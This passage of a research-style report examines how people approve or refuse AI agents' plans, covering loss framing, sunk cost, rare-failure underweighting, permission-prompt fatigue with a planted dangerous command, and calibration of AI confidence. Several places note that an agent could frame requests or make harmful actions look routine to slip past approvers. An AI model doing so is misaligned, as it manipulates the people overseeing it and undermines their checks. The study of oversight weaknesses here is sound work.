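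|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | −3,327 | −2,758 | Approve |
| The present | 0 | −449 | Refuse |

In the first row, diminishing sensitivity alone makes the two options almost equal (−3,302 for the rebuild), because another 1,500 hours matter less on top of 4,000. Most of the gap between the options comes from the weighting function, which gives the 75% chance of failure a weight of only 0.63. Unlike the 3% in the original plan, these probabilities are within the range where Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formulas.

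By expected value, the rebuild is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 27%. The median manager would approve it above about 12% when measuring gains and losses from before the failure, but only above about 51% when measuring them from the present. The first baseline can therefore lead to reckless approvals, and the second to overcautious refusals. An agent can suggest the first baseline by writing "a 25% chance of ending with no loss", and the second by writing "a 75% chance of losing another 1,500 hours".

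### Gambling after a win or a loss

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, used real money to study how earlier results affect risk-taking. People gambled more after a win, as if they were playing with the casino's money instead of their own, which Thaler and Johnson called the house money effect. After a loss, according to a summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people usually became more cautious, but they were more attracted to gambles that could win back what they had lost (the break-even effect).

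In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman repeated three of the problems online with 504 Americans, who only imagined the win or loss.

| Earlier result | Choice | Gambled, original | Gambled, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or no change | 70% | 28% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or no change | 40% | 17% |
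| Lost $30 | 33% chance of winning $30, or a sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

People in the replication still gambled more after a win than after a loss, but most refused every gamble, including the one that could erase their loss. The lack of real money may explain part of the difference.

The last problem has nearly the same structure as the disease problem. People who count from before the $30 loss see a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a gamble that will probably leave them with a loss of $30. People who count from after it see a choice between a sure gain of $10 and a one-in-three chance of gaining $30. In the replication, 76% took the sure $10, close to the 72% who chose the sure programme under gain wording in the disease problem. This suggests that most participants in the replication counted from after the loss.

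In another problem, where the options themselves were losses, 56% of Li and Feldman's participants preferred an even chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100. For the hospital, reminding the manager of the failed move may therefore matter less than whether the request describes the rebuild's results as losses.

Diminishing sensitivity may also poorly describe how people feel about a second loss. In the replication, 86% said that losing $9 would hurt more after losing $30 than on its own, compared with 55% and 75% in two original samples. A manager who feels this way would give the extra 1,500 hours more weight than in the calculation above, and might refuse the rebuild even when counting from before the failure.

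People who want to break even after a loss do not always take more risk. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports that racetrack bettors played safe after losses and liked to break even, but did not necessarily choose riskier bets to do so. A manager who wants to recover lost hours might prefer a slow, safe plan that recovers some of them, if the agent offers one.

### Losses on paper and settled losses

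Some studies find that people take more risk after a loss, while others find that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that this depends on whether the loss is realised, meaning that money has moved from one account to another. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss until they sell. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. He called this difference the realization effect.

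Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Each received an envelope with 8 euros and could bet up to 2 euros on each of four throws of a die. A bet paid seven times the stake if the player's number came up and nothing otherwise. After the third throw, one group settled up, so anyone who had lost money took it out of the envelope and handed it to the experimenter. The other group only saw their results on a screen. Everyone then decided how much to bet on the last throw.

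The table shows how people who had lost all three earlier bets changed their stake.

| Earlier losses | Imas | Merkle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | +23 cents | +4 cents |
| Settled | −15 cents | −12 cents |
| Difference | 38 cents | 16 cents |

The difference in the replication could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and people with paper losses barely raised their bets. Merkle and colleagues suggest that a win, which paid seven times the stake, could recover their losses without a larger bet. Among people who had won at least once, those who had not settled up bet 22 cents more on the last throw than those who had, a statistically significant difference. The effect was also clear in the whole sample.

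The realization effect seems to depend on the gamble's odds and payoffs. The die offered a small chance of a large gain. In two further experiments with 304 people, Merkle and colleagues used even bets and bets that were likely to win a little but could lose more, and found no significant effect. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and realised results for the second kind of bet. The hospital's rebuild resembles the die, because success is unlikely but would gain more than failure would lose. A routine repair that will probably help a little but might do serious damage is less likely to produce the effect.

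Investors have also shown caution after settled losses. *Fully Closed* examined people who had to sell their investment funds. On average, they reinvested 83% of the money when the sale produced a gain, but only 40% when it produced a loss.

These results suggest settling the hospital's loss before anyone considers a new plan. The manager could close the failed project and charge the 4,000 hours to this year's budget. If an agent calls the migration "still in progress", the loss remains a paper loss and the rebuild looks like a way to finish the job. But nobody has tested whether closing a project affects decisions about staff-hours in the way that handing over cash affects a bet. Closing the project might also make the manager too cautious to approve a rebuild with a 40% chance of success, which would be worth approving.

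### Sunk cost, escalation and good reasons to continue

A manager might also approve the rebuild because the hospital has already spent so much on the new system. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines the sunk cost effect as the tendency for unrecoverable past investments to influence a decision. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published a well-known paper on it in 1985.

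Sunk cost and break-even seeking can both lead a manager to approve the same rebuild. A manager influenced by sunk cost wants to avoid wasting the new system, and may approve the rebuild even if it cannot recover the lost hours. One who wants to erase the loss would be equally tempted by a different system with the same odds. Asking whether the manager would approve that alternative would help distinguish the two motives.

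Escalation of commitment is the broader pattern of putting more resources into a failing course of action. Barry Staw studied it in a 1976 paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, and Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed its causes in 2012. Sunk cost, break-even seeking and a manager's wish to prove that approving the original move was right can all contribute to it.

Past spending keeps people committed only some of the time. In Li and Feldman's survey, 32% of respondents would go to a game instead of staying home if they had paid $40 for the tickets, compared with 14% if friends had given them the tickets. But 76% would stop playing at a tennis club despite having paid $300 for the year. An earlier loss can also discourage people from spending again. After losing a $10 bill, 90% would still buy a theatre ticket, but only 77% would replace a lost ticket, perhaps because they felt they were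 paying twice for the same play. A manager who charges the rebuild to the same budget as the failed move might refuse it for a similar reason, even if its prospects were good.

The 4,000 hours are lost whether or not the manager approves the rebuild, so the loss itself is not a reason to approve or refuse. But the first attempt may have changed the rebuild's likely result. If records staff have already converted raise its chance of success to 35%, the average result from now on is (0.35 × 4,000) − (0.65 × 1,500) = +425 hours, and the manager should approve the rebuild.

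A chance to stop early can also make the rebuild worthwhile. Suppose the first 300 hours of work would show reliably whether it will succeed. If staff stop when it is going to fail, they lose 300 hours instead of 1,500, and the average result improves from −125 hours to +775, even though the chance of success is still 25%. Breaking even may also be worth more than 4,000 hours, for example if the hospital will lose a contract unless it makes up all the lost time.

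The manager should also consider what the failure implies about the agent's estimates. Suppose the manager was originally 90% sure that the move had a 3% chance of failing, as the agent claimed, and thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 30%. After the failure, Bayes' rule gives the higher figure a probability of

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.03} \approx 0.53$$

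The manager now has good reason to think that the agent underestimated the risk and that its 25% estimate for the rebuild may be too high as well.

### How people judge recovery plans for AI agents

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied which recovery plans people prefer after a computer-use agent has caused harm. These AI agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. A language model wrote the harm scenarios and possible recovery plans. The 230 participants, who all reported programming skills, rated pairs of plans on eight attributes and chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them, producing 1,130 comparisons.

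The table shows how much each additional rating point changed the odds that people would choose a plan when its other ratings stayed the same.

| Attribute | Change in odds | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +29% | Yes |
| Focus on the core problem | +28% | Yes |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% | Yes |
| Likelihood of success | −2% | No |

Long-term resolution, side harms, communication and respect for the user's choices also had no significant effect.

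Li and colleagues suggest that people disliked comprehensive plans because they seemed complex or slow. This may not be the full explanation, because the analysis already adjusted for speed and for focus, which was defined to include avoiding excessive complexity. The result for likelihood of success is more worrying, because the decision about the hospital's rebuild depends on it. But people may have thought the plans in most pairs were about equally likely to work, and likelihood of success mattered more in some technical scenarios.

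These averages are a poor guide to what a particular manager will prefer. When two people rated the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). One participant chose a plan because it stopped further harm immediately, while another rejected a plan because it did nothing about the damage already done.

A rebuild that could erase the entire loss might seem comprehensive, so these preferences could count against it. But the study did not test break-even seeking. Participants had to choose one of two plans, and the researchers did not vary the wording or the baseline. The results therefore cannot show whether people would approve a bad gamble to recover a loss.

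Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on these choices and had it pick one of ten candidate plans for each of 50 recovery tasks. Other people then watched videos of what the agents did. Their judgments implied that they would prefer an agent using this method to the same agent without it 67% of the time. Choosing plans that people like can therefore lead to recoveries that people judge to be better.

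The same method could make approval a weaker check. If the hospital's agent selected its proposals this way, the manager would mostly see plans that already looked fast and focused, so those qualities would be less useful for judging whether a particular plan was worth approving. The manager would do better to ask for evidence supporting the 25% chance of success, and for a point at which staff can stop before losing all 1,500 hours.

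## Repeated approval and the underweighting of rare failures

Most approvals turn out well, so an approver can go a long time without seeing a failure. Suppose the hospital's agent asks every week to update some software. An update that works saves 10 staff-hours, but 3% of updates fail, and each failure loses 500 hours. The average result is (0.97 × 10) − (0.03 × 500) = 9.7 − 15 = −5.3 hours, so the manager should refuse.

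A manager who reads these figures will probably refuse, since people tend to overweight small stated probabilities. But a manager who has approved 20 updates without ever seeing the figures will usually remember 200 hours saved and none lost. Psychologists use the term "description-experience gap" for this difference between choices based on stated probabilities and choices based on observed outcomes.

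### Reading the odds and seeing the outcomes

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two kinds of choice among 100 students in Haifa. Half read the outcomes and probabilities of two options. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money. The table gives the share who chose the gamble in the four problems where the other option was a sure result.

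| Gamble (in points) | Sure result | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The third row most closely resembles approving a plan that rarely fails. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss, yet twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading. Across the experiment's six problems, the groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave the rare outcome too little weight. Only 25 students in each group answered each problem, so the percentages for individual problems are rough.

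Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure after a particular vaccination, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure result. A manager who handles the agent's requests every week is in the doctor's position, while a director who sees one request a year is in the parent's.

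Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later found a smaller gap in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and estimated the gap at 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but much smaller when both were risky. The 20-point figure is the better guide for a manager who can refuse an update and keep software that works. If the old software might also break down, the gap may be much smaller.

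### Why experience gives rare events too little weight

Small samples are the largest cause of this underweighting. Hertwig and colleagues' students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When that outcome was bad, 92% of the students who saw it too rarely went on to choose the option that carried it, compared with 50% of the others. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws across studies, and in 36% of cases people missed at least one possible outcome.

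This led Fox and Hadar to object in 2006 that the gap comes from sampling error. They argued that people who never draw the bad outcome aren't underweighting it, because they are answering a different problem from the people who read the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The meta-analysis partly supports both sides. Sampling error explained more of the gap than any other factor, but a gap remained when researchers had almost eliminated sampling error.

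People may also give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones, and a rare outcome is seldom recent. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves and used the average result of each half to predict the choice. The first half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the second half 75%. However, Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided when to stop drawing. People may stop once the latest draws seem to favor one option clearly, so those draws would match the choice even if they got no extra weight. A manager doesn't decide how many requests arrive, so recency may matter less for approvals than the 2004 result from Hertwig and colleagues suggests.

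People may also weight probabilities differently when they have learned them from experience. Wulff and colleagues found signs of this when one option was safe, which is the case that most resembles approval.

These causes have different remedies. A manager who has seen too few failures needs a longer record or data from other hospitals. One who has seen a representative number, but mostly long ago, needs a reminder of them. Neither remedy would necessarily correct any remaining difference in how managers weight rare failures.

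### What a record without failures can establish

If each approval fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* approvals is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate | 20 approvals | 50 approvals | 100 approvals | 200 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

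If 100 managers each approve 20 of the weekly updates, about 54 will see no failures, 34 will see one, and 12 will see two or more. The failure rate in their records averages 3%, but more than half of the managers see a rate of zero, and the others see at least 5%, which is too high. A manager who has seen no failures may therefore underestimate the risk, even though the record is accurate.

A manager who has seen 20 updates in a row succeed can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 14%. That rate would be low enough to justify approval if a failure lost only as much as a success saved. But the weekly update is worthwhile only if it fails less than 2% of the time (10 / 510). To be 95% confident of that, the manager would need to see about 150 successes in a row, which would take almost three years.

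The formula also assumes that the manager notices every failure. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In the reports that showed whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Most of the unnoticed cases were silent thefts of passwords or keys, reported by security researchers.

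If the manager notices only a share *d* of failures, the chance of a record that looks clean becomes (1 − *dp*)*ⁿ*. With a 3% failure rate and 83% of failures noticed, that chance is 60% over 20 updates, compared with 54% if the manager noticed every failure. The true share may be lower than 83%, because people can't report harm that nobody has noticed.

A clean record is also evidence only about plans like those in it. Twenty successful updates are weak evidence that the agent can safely move the whole booking system, or that a new version that plans differently will be as reliable.

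### Permission prompts, plans and a planted command

A long run of safe requests may also stop approvers from reading new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

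A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 deserved refusal. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users read plans more closely than prompts. It doesn't prove that they are good at spotting dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan when they want a different approach. Closer reading matters for framing because wording can only influence people who read it.

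To test whether people refuse the right prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

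Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so poor human performance supported its decision. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A developer whose own database was in danger might have read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

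The decline during a session has several possible explanations:

- **Fatigue:** Testers were too tired to read closely.
- **Habit:** They had learned to click "approve" without reading.
- **Rarity:** They read the prompt but had seen so many safe ones that they no longer expected a dangerous one.

The study can't separate the effects of fatigue, habit and rarity. Giving some testers a break would test for fatigue, changing the layout of the prompt would test for habit, and showing some testers a few dangerous commands early on would test for rarity. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it chose at random when to show the planted command. If it didn't, testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

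None of the three explains most of the errors. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. They may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

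Even close reading can miss risks that a prompt doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary command for building a program. If the project contains malicious code, the command can also copy the user's private keys. The prompt shows only the build command, so an approver who refuses every prompt that looks dangerous would still approve this one.

### How developers say they handle requests

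In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

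The same survey suggests that attention depends on the request. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. If so, an agent could avoid scrutiny by making a harmful action look like the routine ones before it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were nearly as likely to do this as the rest (61% versus 67%), and the difference could be due to chance.

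Developers who knew of past incidents weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. One possible reason is that developers give their own safe record more weight than reports of what happened to others, as the description-experience gap would suggest. Wu and colleagues didn't ask whether the developers' own agents had ever caused harm, so the survey can't test this.

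Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Careful people may both inspect changes and review actions closely, but a list of exact changes also gives an approver something concrete to check.

Developers may be stricter in principle than in practice. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the figures don't contradict each other. Both rely on self-reports, and neither sample was representative. Of the three studies, only the planted-command study observed what people did.

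### When a stated risk and a record disagree

Approvers often have both a stated probability and a record of outcomes, and in repeated choices the record can soon influence them more. People choosing between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 prefer the sure loss at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to favour the gamble. Putting "3% of updates fail" in every weekly request may therefore not keep the manager cautious for long.

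A clean record should change the manager's estimate, but often only a little. Suppose the manager begins by thinking that a failure rate of 1% and one of 3% are equally likely. After 20 successes, Bayes' rule gives the lower rate a probability of

$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{0.99^{20} + 0.97^{20}} = \frac{0.818}{0.818 + 0.544} \approx 0.60$$

The manager's average estimate of the failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.8%. The record is much stronger evidence against a rate of 30%, which would make 20 successes in a row almost impossible.

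In other cases, people trust the description too much and learn too little from outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

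In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
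| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so about 19 and 12 treated patients would have recovered. Anyone who compared these totals instead of the recovery rates would conclude that the labels were right. In the second experiment, the physicians also needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they withheld the drug from only about seven of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive.

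The effect may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI system. The physicians also had no other information about the patients, whereas in practice doctors can check a patient's history and order tests. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI system had been validated, so they may have assumed that it had.

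Failures were common in these experiments, with 30% of treated patients not recovering. If physicians can miss a false label after 60 such cases, a manager is even less likely to discover one when failures occur only 3% of the time.

The hospital would face the same problem if its agent labelled updates "low risk" or "high risk" and the manager approved most of the first kind and few of the second. The manager would see more successes among the "low risk" updates even if the labels meant nothing. To check the labels, the hospital would have to compare failure rates instead of totals, and run some of the refused "high risk" updates on a copy of the system to see whether they fail more often.

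## Confidence and uncertainty shown with an AI recommendation

An agent that labels an update "low risk" is stating its confidence in rough terms. It could give a number instead, such as "90% confident". The number would help the manager only if it is accurate and the manager acts on it.

### Calibration

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system that assigns 90% confidence to 100 statements, of which 75 are right, is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a system's statements by confidence level, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

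An error of 15 percentage points in an agent's stated confidence can reverse a decision. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes a series of plans that each save 1,000 staff-hours if they work and lose 4,000 if they fail. Such a plan is worth approving only if its chance of working is above 80%. If the agent states a 90% chance, approving the plans would appear to save an average of 500 hours each, but if the true chance is 75%, they lose an average of 250.

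An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a manager tell good plans from bad ones. This happens if three quarters of the agent's plans work and it gives every plan 75% confidence. Researchers use "discrimination" to mean how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

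### Confidence in the advice and the chance of success

An agent that says it is "90% confident" in a plan could mean that the plan has a 90% chance of working, or that approving it is 90% likely to be the better decision. These two probabilities can differ widely. The rebuild after the failed move was worth approving with a 35% chance of success because success would save so much, so an agent could be 90% sure that the manager should approve it and still expect it to fail. The original move had a 97% chance of working but was a worse choice than waiting for an update that was certain to arrive.

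The hospital can check the agent's estimates of the chance of success by counting how many of its plans worked. It can hardly check the agent's confidence in its advice, because it rarely learns what would have happened if the manager had given the other answer. A request for approval should therefore give the chance of success separately and label both figures.

Even researchers' displays of AI certainty can be confusing. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw an AI system judge a claim false "with 31% certainty". The figure came from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It was not the chance that "false" was right, because the system had only two verdicts to choose from and should have answered "true" if "false" had only a 31% chance.

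### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured both in cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with help from a simulated assistant, which was right 71% of the time and displayed calibrated confidence. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

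When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study did not assign levels of trust, so trusting doctors may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the screen showed calibrated confidence throughout, and this did not prevent either kind of error.

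### Whether people act on a confidence score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test in which 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They had help from a model that was right about 84% of the time. Half the participants also read how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. They trusted the model more when this number was high, as they should have, but their predictions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that a low number helps only people who know something the model doesn't, because people have to answer the doubtful cases themselves.

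An approver is in a better position, because they can refuse a plan. Suppose the agent proposes 100 plans with the stakes above. Half have a 95% chance of working and half have a 65% chance, and the agent reports both figures correctly. On average, the first 50 plans would save 37,500 hours in total and the other 50 would lose 37,500. A manager who approves everything therefore gains nothing on average, even though the agent is well calibrated, while one who refuses every plan below 80% gains 37,500 hours with no more information than the agent has.

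People may also respond to a stated probability without taking it at face value. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people rain forecasts from a neural network and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment used loan applications. Calibrating the rain forecasts reduced their expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but this alone did not bring decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions followed the forecasts more closely after a further correction based on prospect theory's weighting function. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the corrected system displays 90% when it means 80%. Participants reported about the same trust in every version.

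The correction makes the displayed number false. With the parameter that Nizri and colleagues used, a 3% chance that the Saturday move fails would appear as about 0.75%. A manager who kept records would find that such moves failed four times as often as the agent claimed. Following a forecast closely also doesn't necessarily make a decision better. A couple may sensibly move an outdoor wedding indoors when the chance of rain is only 30%.

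### What readers infer from a model's wording

Language models usually answer without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how much to trust the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those judgments with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its answer. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The table shows how well the participants' estimates and the models' confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones.

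| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 78% | 59% |

Readers did little better than guessing, although the models' own probabilities contained useful information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. These models are now old, and the gaps may differ for newer ones.

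In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of varying length that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers were more confident in the answer when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the answer came with only a statement of how sure the model was. So an agent could gain a manager's confidence just by writing more.

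Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where it did. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

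Kim and colleagues tested similar first-person wording in 2024. Warren and colleagues report that people in that study relied less on wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...".

### Explanations that change confidence

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

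| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

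Radiology trainees showed a similar pattern when they reviewed mammograms a second time with an AI's output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group took a second look without the AI, so the second look alone may have raised confidence.

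Explanations did improve accuracy in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, where 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on six of them.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
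| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%, although they still missed more than half of its errors. The explanations may have helped because readers can easily check an argument in words against a question in words, whereas they have to turn an explanation of a visual pattern back into a picture. The probabilities may have helped little because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

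Like a logic question, a request for approval is an argument in words, so a manager can check its reasoning. But a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while the manager cannot tell from the request for the Saturday move whether 97% is the right figure.

An explanation could also describe why the system is uncertain. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people, who each judged eight AI verdicts on factual claims and decided whether to use each one or do more research. One group read what made the system more or less certain, such as conflict between two documents. Another read the reasons for the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. The groups used the AI's verdicts about equally often (52%, 58% and 54%, respectively), and the differences could be due to chance.

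The certainty figure had a clearer effect. Participants used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Each certainty level had equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so following the figure could not have made anyone more accurate. The high- and low-certainty verdicts were also about different claims, which may account for part of the gap.

Participants relied most on the source documents, which were one click away. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who read an explanation. Some people may therefore rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking the evidence.

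Many people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one AI explanation, and 87% of the participants who were shown it did not follow it. Some may have read it and ignored it as a mistake, but in 44.8% of cases overall, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. The AI also agreed with each person's first choice on that question, and people spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. If an agent mentions its doubts only in the fourth paragraph, a manager who already likes the plan may never see them.

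### A warning attached to each recommendation

Physicians are vulnerable to wrong AI advice even after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored this half 7.6 percentage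 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

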